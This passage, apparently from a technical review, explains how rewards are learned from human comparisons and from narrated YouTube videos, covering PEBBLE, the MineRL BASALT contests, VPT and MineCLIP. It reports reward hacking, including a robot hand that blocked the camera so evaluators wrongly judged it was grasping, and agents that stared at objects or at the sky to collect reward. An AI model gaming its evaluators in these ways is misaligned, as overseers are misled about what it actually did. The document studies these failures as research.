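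If the robot is spinning backwards at 5 radians per second at a height of 1.5 metres, with a `vel_act` of 2 and a backward speed of 1, its reward is 5 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 8.5. If it is at the same height but not spinning, its reward is 0, because the spin multiplies everything else. The agent therefore earns nothing for jumping without turning over. A forward roll normally earns a negative reward.

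The function has no term for completing a turn or landing upright. Presumably a robot that lands badly can't keep spinning, so landing well increases its reward indirectly. There is no obvious reason for the weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Someone who wanted a neater flip would have to guess which weight to change or what term to add, whereas with comparisons they could keep picking the neater clip.

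The hand-written reward also produced a backflip, which OpenAI calls "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on comparisons. But the researchers were judging their own two videos, and they had also given the 900 answers, so the learned reward reflected their taste. The comparison of times is also rough, since it ignores the work of building the system that collects and learns from the answers, though that system can be reused for other tasks. With the same settings, Christiano and colleagues used 800 answers to teach a simulated two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them.

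### A hand in front of the camera

The reward model can only be as good as the evaluators' answers. In one OpenAI experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that on the evaluator's screen the robot seemed to be holding it.

This is reward hacking, but the cause differs from that of the circling boat in CoastRunners. The reward model had correctly learned what the evaluator preferred, but the evaluator was mistaken about what the clips showed. More answers from the same camera angle would have reinforced the error. The agent didn't need any notion of deceiving someone, because training favours whatever evaluators approve of, and they approved of an apparent grasp. OpenAI solved this case by adding thick white lines to the picture to help evaluators judge depth. That fix depended on somebody noticing the problem, which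 is easier with a robot hand than with behaviour that evaluators can't inspect as closely.

### Why the questions have to continue during training

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the answers at the start of training, but the results were poor and sometimes odd. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that kept repeating the same sequence.

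The cause is distribution shift. Early clips show an agent that plays badly, so the human comparisons teach the reward model to recognise a beginner's mistakes. As the agent trains, it reaches situations that no one has judged, where the reward model has to extrapolate. RL then steers the agent towards whatever the reward model overrates. Here, the reward model had presumably learned to penalise missing the ball but had learned too little about winning a point, so an endless rally scored well.

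If the evaluators keep comparing clips, their choices tend to correct the mistake. When the agent starts to play endless rallies, the evaluators see clips of them and prefer clips in which the agent wins a point, which changes the reward model. More comparisons wouldn't have solved the grasping problem, because the evaluators would have kept approving the wrong clips.

The early answers still matter, since without them the agent has no goal. In the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the answers from an untrained agent, then gradually reduced the rate of collection, which had halved after 2 million steps. For Atari, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers so that it would give enough weight to the agent's current behaviour.

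This means someone has to label while the agent learns, at roughly the right pace. One contractor who didn't keep to the schedule caused irregular progress on a Hopper task. A new agent that learns the same task in a different way may also need new comparisons. MineDojo's cow formula, by contrast, works at any stage of training and for any number of agents without further human effort.

### Getting by with fewer answers

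Much of the later research on control tasks has tried to reduce the number of comparisons people must make. PEBBLE, a method by Lee and colleagues, does this partly by letting the agent explore without a task before people compare its behaviour. An untrained agent mostly twitches, which gives people little to compare. PEBBLE first rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so people's first comparisons cover more varied behaviour.

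PEBBLE also reuses old experience. The RL algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used learn only from fresh behaviour, partly because stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. After each change, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for everything the agent has done so far. The agent therefore learns more from each step, and people have less training to supervise.

With PEBBLE, the Hopper learned a backflip from 50 human answers instead of 900. The researchers again gave the answers themselves, and nobody measured which backflip was better, so the 18-fold reduction is only a rough estimate. They also trained a simulated walking robot on the hand-written reward from a standard benchmark, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human answers, it learned to use both legs.

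Robot arm tasks needed far more answers. Lee and colleagues used between 2,500 and 50,000 scripted answers on tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs such as opening a drawer. At 4 seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person about 55 hours. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports needing about 20 times fewer questions on Meta-World after first training the reward model on other tasks. Those other tasks also need answers, so the overall saving depends on how many new tasks reuse that model.

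A reward model can also learn from behaviour that nobody has judged. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, trained part of the reward model to predict what happens after each action, so every step the agent takes is a training example. On a simulated walking task with 50 scripted answers, their agents averaged 66% of the return of agents trained on the true reward, compared with 21% for PEBBLE, which needed 500 answers to reach 74%. The gains were smaller with robot arms, where one of the two versions of the method failed completely.

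*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chose clips that should be easy for a person to compare, with plenty of movement and in different directions. It also encouraged the agent to explore places that resembled preferred clips but were seldom visited. On a door-lock task, its agents succeeded nearly 100% of the time after 250 scripted answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the agent learn a model of its surroundings and use it to plan ahead, favoring actions whose results or rewards were still uncertain. Averaged over all of training on ten Meta-World tasks, the agent succeeded 76.1% of the time, compared with 60.8% and 61.6% for two earlier methods. A version that planned ahead but didn't seek out uncertainty reached 62.6%, so most of the improvement came from looking for informative experience. The agent succeeded only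 29.9% of the time at hammering a nail.

Nearly all of these comparisons use scripted answers, which require the reward function that an open-ended task lacks. Scripted answers also leave out the mistakes people make when they are tired or press the wrong key. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, the success rate of their clip-selection method fell on both tasks they tested. Christiano and colleagues allowed for 10% of answers being random, which would make only about 5% wrong, since a random choice between two clips is right half the time. Zhou and Biyik also tried answers from a crowd of people, but none of their five methods predicted these well, probably because the people wanted different things.

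PEBBLE has done less well in tests with real people. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 questions about a simulated arm opening a window, and PEBBLE did poorly with so few answers. Agents learned faster and succeeded more often when the researchers started with a rough hand-written reward and used the answers to learn a correction for what it missed.

Researchers normally have to collect new human answers for each task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, avoided this by collecting 100 answers on each of two or three related tasks and none on the new one. Their method finds pairs of clips in the old tasks that differ in the same way as a pair in the new task, for instance because one movement is more direct, and reuses the old answers. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and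 put an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for an earlier transfer method. The approach relies on people wanting similar things in the old and new tasks. Wang and colleagues say it is still an open problem to transfer preferences to a task where people care about a quality that none of the old tasks involved.

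## Minecraft tasks judged by people, and what the judging costs

The clips that taught the Hopper its backflip lasted a second or two. Experienced Minecraft players take about six and a half minutes to build a small house, and two seconds of that work would tell an evaluator very little about whether the house will be any good. In the MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022, researchers trained agents for tasks of this kind, and people judged the results by watching videos. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, set four tasks, each as a paragraph of English with no reward function:

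- find a cave
- make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build an animal pen beside a village house and get a pair of matching animals into it
- build a new house in a village

Entrants could train their agents by any method. The organisers gave them recordings of people doing each task, with every key press and mouse movement. The 2022 recordings total 361 hours, and Milani and colleagues later released them with the judges' answers in the BEDD dataset.

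### The village house, clause by clause

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the 2022 instructions. In the house task, the agent has 12 minutes and a stock of materials suited to several kinds of village. A programmer with full access to the game's data could try to turn each clause of the instructions into code.

"Build a new house" is as hard to define as the haunted house, and the house must also be "in the style of the village". A programmer could reward using the same types of block as the neighbouring houses, but a solid cube of the right planks would pass. Comparing roof shapes and window spacing as well would rule out the cube, but an exact copy of the house next door would then score highest. The organisers wrote that they were more interested in slight deviations that keep the style. The reward should therefore rise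 with similarity up to some point and then fall, but nobody can say where that point is.

The example given of "an appropriate location" is next to the path through the village. Distance to the path is easy to compute, but a house beside the path can still block a neighbour's front door.

To score "without harming the village", the programmer could save a copy of the village at the start and subtract points for every block that changes, but this would also penalise reshaping the ground to make room, which the organisers allowed. The reward would have to distinguish digging into a slope from digging up a farm. The organisers listed some kinds of harm (taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, attacking villagers), but only as examples, and the list doesn't include walling a villager in. An agent can avoid doing harm by standing still, so the programmer also has to decide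 how much damage to accept for a good house.

Finally, the agent must give a brief tour by turning slowly so that all the walls and the roof are visible. Code can measure the turning, but checking that the walls and roof are visible requires first identifying which blocks belong to the house.

Simpler measurements are available, but they are easy to exploit. In the recordings, players clicked the right mouse button about 180 times per house, mostly to place blocks. Milani and colleagues suggest watching this number during training but warn against rewarding it, because an agent could earn the reward just by clicking.

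The contest rules banned most of this code anyway. Entrants could not take extra information from the simulator, even during training, because real-world tasks rarely come with a perfect simulator.

### From videos to scores

Shah and colleagues used human judges because the tasks have no formal definition of success, which an automatic measure would probably need. A judge read the task, watched videos of two agents that had started in the same place in the same world, and chose the better one or called a draw. In 2022, judges also explained their choice in writing and answered more specific questions. For the house-building task, these included whether the agent had harmed the village and which agent's building better matched the village's style.

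The organisers turned the verdicts into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for games. TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. When a judge prefers agent A to agent B, A's estimate goes up and B's goes down, by more if the estimates are uncertain. The organisers also used the ratings to choose which pair to show next, aiming for the comparison that would reduce the uncertainty most.

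To combine the four tasks, they normalised each estimate x as

score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

where μ is the average estimate on that task and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the estimates spread. If the average is 2 and σ is 0.5, an agent with an estimate of 2.5 scores 0.5. Dividing by σ itself would give it 1. The minimum of 1 matters when all the agents fail in much the same way, because tiny differences could otherwise decide the contest. The final score is the average over the four tasks.

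These scores are relative, so an agent with a score of 0 is about average among those rated and may never have finished a task. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that all entries got similar scores on the house task that year because none had made much progress. They also caution against comparing scores between years, and they think repeating the 2021 judging might have reordered the top three.

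Judges often couldn't tell which of two agents had done better. In 2022 they called a draw in 28% of comparisons for the cave task, 31% for the waterfall task, and 44% each for the pen and house tasks. The draw rate in 2021 was 80%. Better agents may explain the drop, but the organisers had also switched from a few contractors to 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

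These workers had strong records on the site and had passed a Minecraft quiz, but Milani and colleagues still discarded 417 answers (12%) after finding duplicated or irrelevant text in the written explanations. Checking for such text isn't possible when judges only press a button. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that 10% of their answers were random, which looks about right here.

### VPT: acting without a reward

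All five of the 2022 prize-winning teams built on VPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft from online videos. The web has plenty of such videos, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* describes a way round this in three steps:

1. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse. The researchers used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that works out which action a player took from the frames before and after it.
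2. This model labelled about 70,000 hours of web video with its best guesses at the actions.
3. A second network, the policy, learned to predict each labelled action from the frames up to that moment. Copying recorded actions in this way is called behavioural cloning.

The first step needs little data because the model can use later frames. If a menu is open in the next frame, the player has probably just pressed the key that opens it. The model got 90.6% of key presses right, and later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have worked nearly as well.

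None of these steps scores behaviour. VPT does what players in the videos tended to do next, and nobody can ask it to do a particular task. In an hour of play it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. OpenAI's researchers then trained a version of it with RL, using hand-set rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. This version obtained the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, whereas a network trained from scratch earned almost no reward. Imitation had solved much of the exploration problem, but the researchers still needed a list of items to reward, and the BASALT tasks have no such list.

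The standard 2022 entry was the organisers' baseline, VPT fine-tuned by behavioural cloning on recordings of each task. Cloning gives every recorded action the same weight, however important it is to the task. The 2021 baseline, a simpler cloned agent, learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one, presumably because pouring the water takes up a tiny fraction of a recording. A reward for making a waterfall would single out that moment. According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), the fine-tuned VPT agent also has trouble carrying out long plans, such as building a house, because it sees only a short stretch of its own past.

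### Why the scripts won in 2022

The table gives the normalised scores for the main entries, two expert human players and an agent that acted at random.

| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
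| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp's team noticed that every task involves walking around, finding the right spot and then doing the job. They used a fine-tuned VPT for the walking, and trained image detectors on about 26,000 labelled pictures to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts handled most of the rest. To build the house, the agent found flat ground and ran fixed sequences of actions that put up pillars, walls and a door. This worked better than anything the other teams had learned from data, but the programmers supplied the building knowledge and would have to write new scripts for a new kind of building.

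UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the player did next. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), which describes this agent, reports that it beat all the other learning-based entries on three of the four tasks.

KAIROS and KABasalt followed the approach of Christiano and colleagues most closely, and the contest's advisers gave both teams research prizes for their ideas. KAIROS combined imitation of the recordings with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of videos of the agent. KABasalt planned to imitate first and then learn from preferences, but the team had to spend much of its effort getting VPT to work with standard RL software. Both scored slightly below the cloning baseline, though the gaps are too small to mean much.

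These results are weak evidence against learning from preferences, because the contest allowed so little training and feedback. When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents to check them, they allowed at most four days on one older graphics processor (an NVIDIA K80) and 10 hours of human feedback across all four tasks. VPT's RL training on the diamond pickaxe took about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or more than 200,000 hours of play, with a reward that was already known, whereas a preference-learning agent also has to learn the reward. The contest does show that, on a small budget, teams scored better by labelling pictures and writing scripts than by learning from preferences.

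The 2021 contest was even less of a test of learning from human preferences, since none of the top teams used live human feedback. The third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model on comparisons between clips, but for lack of time they used a program to judge the clips. The program always ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these rankings with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training the agent with it didn't visibly improve the results, and the team left it out of the final entry. The model may have learned to distinguish a person from a bot without learning what makes a good waterfall.

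Learning from the recordings alone worked better that year. The second-placed team, obsidian, used IQ-Learn, an inverse reinforcement learning method that learns a single function from which both a reward and a policy can be derived. With little task-specific engineering, it scored 0.61, just behind the 0.67 of the winner, KAIROS. KAIROS used scripts and an image classifier in 2021, much as GoUp did a year later.

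### What 900 comparisons would cost

The 3,049 comparisons that Milani and colleagues kept from 2022 took 273 hours, or about 5.4 minutes each. The table compares this with the 3 to 5 seconds it took to judge a pair of short clips, using the numbers of answers from the earlier experiments.

| Answers | Earlier use | At 4 seconds each | At 5.4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | backflip with PEBBLE | 3 minutes | 4.5 hours |
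| 900 | original backflip | 1 hour | 81 hours |
| 5,500 | one Atari game | 6 hours | 492 hours |

The contest's 10 hours of feedback would be enough for about 112 comparisons, or 28 for each task if a team divided them equally. At the 2022 draw rate, about 16 of the 28 house comparisons would produce a winner. House videos also took the longest to judge, at 375 seconds on average.

Workers received $3.75 per answer, so 900 answers would cost $3,375. The organisers had intended to pay $15 an hour and expected each answer to take 15 minutes. Answers took only about 5 minutes, so workers earned about $44 an hour. At the intended hourly rate, 900 answers would cost about $1,200.

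These figures are only a guide to the cost of training, because the judges were evaluating finished agents. They answered about nine questions per comparison and wrote an explanation of about 37 words. Someone who only had to pick the better house could work faster, especially from pictures of the finished building. But pictures wouldn't show whether the agent had attacked a villager while building it. No one knows how many answers it would take to train an agent to build a good house. The 900 used for the backflip may well be too few, because a backflip is one short movement that the robot repeats.

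Milani and colleagues suggest using the stored answers to train automatic judges for early testing, with people still making the final evaluation.

### Replacing the judges with rules

Some later work on these tasks replaces human judges with simple rules. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), an agent succeeds at the cave task if it enters a cave and stays there for more than five seconds. This rule is easy to apply and loses little compared with human judgment, since whether an agent has found a cave is not subjective.

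*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used rules to judge all four tasks when testing Mirror, another agent that learns without a reward. One network, trained on Minecraft recordings and then on videos of the task, generates a short video of what a competent player would do next. A second network guesses which keys and mouse movements would produce what the video shows, and the agent tries them. The second network learns what those actions really do from every attempt, successful or not, so its guesses improve. Mirror needed only five hours of play and no record of human key presses.

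Mirror found a cave in 9 of 11 test worlds and succeeded at the waterfall in 4 of 11, which required placing the water and ending the episode with the waterfall in view. Human players succeeded 95% of the time at the cave task and 100% at the waterfall. Mirror and every other learned agent in the comparison scored zero on the pen and the house, so as of October 2026 they still could not build the village house.

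GoUp's scripts passed the pass-or-fail house test in 10 of 11 worlds, nearly matching the human players, who passed every time. But Ryu and colleagues took GoUp's episodes from the 2022 contest, where judges gave its houses a score of 1.11 and the human players' houses 2.28 and 2.34. An agent trained on that test would get no extra reward for building a better house than GoUp's scripts did.

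## MineCLIP: a reward learned from narrated YouTube videos

VPT learned from online Minecraft videos by working out which keys the players had pressed, but it did not use what they said. Many players talk as they play, often describing what is on the screen. Fan and colleagues used this narration to train MineCLIP, a reward model they released with MineDojo in 2022. MineCLIP takes a short video clip and a goal in English, such as "shear a sheep", and returns a score for how well they match. To get a reward for another task, a designer only has to type another sentence, and nobody has to watch and compare the agent's attempts.

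### From narration to a score

Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated videos from YouTube, with 33 years of play and 2.2 billion words of transcript. They took 640,000 pairs of text and video from this collection in three steps:

1. They searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items, and kept passages that contained one.
2. They extended each passage by a random amount, up to the 77 word-pieces that the model can take in.
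3. They chose a random moment within the passage and cut out 8 to 16 seconds of video around it.

Nobody checked whether a clip showed what the narrator was talking about.

MineCLIP has two encoders, neural networks that turn their input into a list of 512 numbers. The text encoder takes a sentence. The video encoder takes 16 frames, turns each into a list and combines the lists into one. Fan and colleagues built one version of the video encoder that averages the lists, which is quick but loses the order of the frames, and another that combines them with attention, which can take the order into account. Both encoders started from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and training adjusted only the last layers of CLIP and the new parts.

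The training method is contrastive, meaning that the model learns by telling right pairs from wrong ones. The program takes a batch of pairs. For each clip, its own narration is the right answer and the other narrations in the batch are wrong answers. If v is the list of numbers for the clip and t⁺ is the list for its own narration, the probability that the model gives to the right answer is

p = exp(v·t⁺/λ) / Σ exp(v·t/λ)

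Here v·t is the similarity between the two lists, found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The sum covers every narration in the batch, and λ controls how much small differences in similarity count. The loss is −ln p, plus a corresponding term for picking the right clip for each narration.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and a batch has three narrations. A clip's similarity to its own narration is 0.3, and its similarities to the other two are 0.2 and 0.1. Then p is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the first similarity to 0.5, p becomes 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07. With only two narrations, the formula for p is the Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips.

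A model can often find the right narration just by detecting a sheep in the picture. It seldom has to distinguish whether the player has sheared the sheep, is about to shear it, or is walking past it, though that distinction is most of what matters for a reward.

The agent's video also differs from the YouTube clips. MineCLIP was trained on sets of 16 frames spread over 8 to 16 seconds. During RL, it scores the agent's latest 16 frames, which would cover less than one second at the game's usual 20 steps a second. Untrained agents also jerk the camera, which human players rarely do, and Fan and colleagues found that this made the reward much worse. They added a penalty for abrupt changes in the agent's choice of actions, so the agent had to learn to move more like a human player before MineCLIP could score it properly.

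### DIRECT and DELTA

To score the agent, MineCLIP compares the latest frames with N sentences, one of which is the goal. For "shear a sheep", the others include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". The formula from training turns the similarities into probabilities, and P is the probability of the goal. Fan and colleagues tried two ways of making a reward from P. The one they named DIRECT is

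r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

With four sentences, a random guess would give the goal a probability of 0.25. The agent earns 0.35 for that step if P is 0.6, and 0 if P is 0.2.

The reward depends on which wrong sentences the designer chooses. When a sheep fills the screen, "shear a sheep" and "hunt a sheep" both fit, so the probability is split between them. If the designer replaced "hunt a sheep" with "find an ocean", the reward for the same picture would probably be higher.

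DELTA rewards the change in P since the previous step:

r = P now − P one step ago

The table compares them for an invented episode in which the agent must find a Nether portal, a glowing doorway to another part of the game. The example again uses four sentences.

| Event | P | DIRECT | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode starts | 0.20 | 0 | – |
| Portal comes into view | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Agent stands and stares | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 |
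| Agent keeps staring | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Agent walks closer | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Agent looks away | 0.20 | 0 | −0.55 |

Under DIRECT, an agent that stared at the portal for 500 steps would collect 175 points before discounting. Fan and colleagues saw agents behave this way, looking at the object without going up to it and using it. Walking closer gives slightly more reward in the table, but an agent that is still learning to walk will often lose sight of the portal on the way and stop receiving reward.

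Under DELTA, staring earns no reward after the first glance. The rewards cancel as in potential-based shaping, so the undiscounted total is P at the end minus P at the start, which is zero here. But DELTA still doesn't reward the agent for approaching if P has already levelled off at a distance.

DELTA worked better for portals and other things that don't move, but it failed on the animal tasks. The table gives the percentage success rates for both formulas and for a version that used P directly as the reward.

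| Task | DIRECT | P itself | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

A likely reason is that animals move. If a cow wanders behind a tree, P falls and the agent loses points under DELTA, whatever it did. When the cow reappears, the agent gets the points back without having done anything to help. Subtracting one noisy estimate from another makes this worse, because the reward then contains the noise of both.

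The failure of P itself is more surprising, because DIRECT differs from it only by the subtraction and the floor at zero. P may have failed because it rewards the agent even for aimless wandering. At 0.25 a step and a discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever is worth about 25 points, while killing an animal ends the episode and stops the reward.

Fan and colleagues therefore used DIRECT for animals and monsters and DELTA for the creative tasks. MineCLIP saves the designer from writing a formula for each task, but the team still had to run experiments to learn which formula suits each kind of task.

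### Twelve tasks and five rewards

The main experiment covered eight programmatic tasks, which have a success test, and four creative tasks, which don't. Fan and colleagues trained one agent for each group of four tasks, repeated the training three times and tested each agent on 200 episodes per task. The table shows average success rates in per cent. "Success only" is a sparse reward, and "untuned CLIP" is OpenAI's model without training on Minecraft.

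| Task | MineCLIP (attention) | MineCLIP (average) | Hand-written | Success only | Untuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
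| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fight an Enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find a Nether portal | 37.4 | 89.8 | – | – | 26.3 |
| Find an ocean | 33.4 | 54.3 | – | – | 9.9 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 | 88.1 | – | – | 0.0 |
| Lay a carpet | 97.6 | 98.8 | – | – | 0.0 |

Over the eight programmatic tasks, the attention version of MineCLIP averaged a 37.2% success rate, against 7.2% for the sparse reward. YouTube narration clearly contained information that an agent could use. Frame order also seems to matter in the animal tasks, where the version that averages frames, and so discards their order, hardly ever succeeded.

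Guidance from untuned CLIP was worse than none. Agents beat the spider almost half the time when they got only the success reward, but never when they also followed CLIP. Fan and colleagues suggest that Minecraft's blocky animals look so unlike real ones that CLIP's scores misled the agents.

The researchers also tested two new tasks on an agent already trained on the original twelve. Further training with MineCLIP's reward for the new task's sentence raised its success rate from 1.3% to 46.0% at hunting a pig, and from 1.6% to 36.5% at collecting string from a spider. Agents trained from scratch with the same reward and the same small amount of practice reached 0% on the pig task and 12.5% on the spider task. Typing a new sentence therefore produced a usable reward, but mainly for an agent that could already chase and hit things.

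### Did MineCLIP match the hand-written rewards?

Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written rewards and report that it did better on three tasks. In the table, the attention version beats the hand-written reward on only two tasks, milking a cow (by 1.7 points) and hunting a cow (by 35.2). The third must be fighting a zombie, where the averaging version scored 72.3% and the hand-written reward 49.8%. But the averaging version did worse than the hand-written reward on the other seven programmatic tasks, so getting to three requires choosing the better version for each task after seeing the results.

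Fan and colleagues compared the attention version with the hand-written rewards over the eight tasks using a paired t-test, which checks whether the average gap between two sets of results is larger than chance would easily produce. The p-value was 0.40, and they conclude that the two are comparable.

A high p-value can also mean that the test had too little data to find a difference. MineCLIP trailed the hand-written rewards by 7.4 points on average, and the eight pairs of numbers give a 95% confidence interval from 27 points behind to 12 points ahead. The results are as consistent with a large disadvantage for MineCLIP as with parity. The individual numbers are also uncertain. Success at milking with MineCLIP varied by about 37 points either way between the three runs. MineCLIP's largest win, a 73% improvement on the cow hunt, is measured against the hand-written reward's average, which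 varied about as much.

On these eight tasks, MineCLIP's agents received an extra reward when the simulator confirmed that they had succeeded, so the experiment tested MineCLIP as shaping on top of a correct sparse reward. Fan and colleagues also had the agents imitate good episodes, including every episode that the simulator marked as successful. The hand-written rewards had the same advantages, so the comparison was fair. But the results for cows and spiders can't show how MineCLIP performs on a task with no success test, which is the kind of task that learned rewards are meant for.

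### Grading the creative tasks with MineCLIP

On the four creative tasks, MineCLIP was the only reward and was also used to measure success. Fan and colleagues had no separate success test, so they averaged MineCLIP's score over each episode and counted the episode as a success if the average was above a threshold. An agent that had found a way to get high scores without digging a hole would therefore have been counted as succeeding at the digging task.

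To check the judge, they had people pick out 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each task, and compared MineCLIP's verdicts with theirs. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of episodes MineCLIP passed that people also passed, and recall is the share of episodes people passed that MineCLIP also passed. The attention version scored between 97.4 and 100 out of 100 on the four tasks. But untuned CLIP reached 98.4 for finding an ocean, so some of these tasks required little more than recognising a large area of water.

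Agreement was lower on harder tasks. Fan and colleagues labelled 50 YouTube clips for each of five further tasks and mixed them with clips of other things. MineCLIP scored 95.9 on "ride a minecart", 91.4 on "build a fence", 85.0 on "build a swimming pool", 78.7 on "build a farm" and 63.7 on "build a house". The averaging version scored 37.4 on "build a house".

An F1 score of 63.7 is lower than the 66.7 that a judge would get by passing every clip, if half the clips showed a house being built (a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1). The clips also came from human players, who weren't trying to fool the model, whereas an agent trained on this reward would search for whatever MineCLIP wrongly accepts as building a house. Fan and colleagues describe MineCLIP as a proof of concept and say that human judgment remains important for such tasks.

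### An agent that watched the sky

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) re-examined the videos in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*. They found that narrators often talk about something that isn't on the screen, and that the automatic transcripts contain many errors. When they used the released MineCLIP to train an agent to hunt a chicken, the agent kept looking up at the sky, apparently because the sky scored well for "hunt a chicken". All four training runs ended with a success rate of zero.

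The agents that stared at the portal had found the right object, but here the high score was a false positive because there was no chicken. Switching from DIRECT to DELTA would have stopped the steady reward, but the agent would still have received some reward for looking up.

Exactly which narration caused this is hard to trace. MineDojo's *MineCLIP*, the official code release, includes the trained model and a larger collection from which its 640,000 clips came, but not the list of clips themselves. Jiang and colleagues made their own training set in four stages:

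- They produced new transcripts with a speech-recognition model and added punctuation, so that each text was made of whole sentences.
- They kept sentences that mention things in the game.
- They split each 16-second clip where the scene changed and kept the part that best fitted the words.
- From 1.28 million pairs, they kept the half in which the words and the picture matched best.

For the last stage, they favoured clips in which the creature or object in the narration was visible and large, and chose the rest by overall similarity. They measured both with the original MineCLIP, which had been trained on the bad pairs they were trying to remove.

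### Swapping labels by size

Even with cleaner data, a model can match a clip to its narration without measuring the player's progress. Jiang and colleagues found that MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the target was in view, whether near or far. Their model, CLIP4MC, uses the target's size on the screen as a stand-in for progress.

To measure the size, they had MineCLIP score each small patch of the picture for "cow", kept the patches where "cow" beat every other name on the list, and drew a box round the largest connected group. They first tried giving less weight to pairs with a small target. This didn't work, because the model still learned to separate right pairs from wrong ones, only with less pressure. So they made some of the right pairs wrong. During training, the program swaps the correct clip for a random one with probability

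P_swap = 0.5 × max(1 − A / (0.02 × S), 0)

where A is the area of the box and S is the area of the whole picture. A frame of 160 by 256 pixels has an area of 40,960, and 2% of that is about 819. A distant cow in a box of 10 by 10 pixels gives a swap probability of 0.44. At 20 by 20 pixels the probability is 0.26, and at 29 by 29 it is zero. The model often sees the narration about a distant cow paired with the wrong clip, so it becomes less confident about such views. The upper limit of 0.5 keeps the right pairs from being wrong most of the time.

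The agents received the DIRECT reward multiplied by 0.1, plus 100 points for real success. The table shows average success rates over four runs, in per cent, with the standard error (a measure of each average's uncertainty).

| Task | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP on cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 39.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 ± 16.7 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 45.9 ± 7.2 |
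| Hunt a pig | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 30.6 ± 8.4 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 26.1 ± 3.5 |

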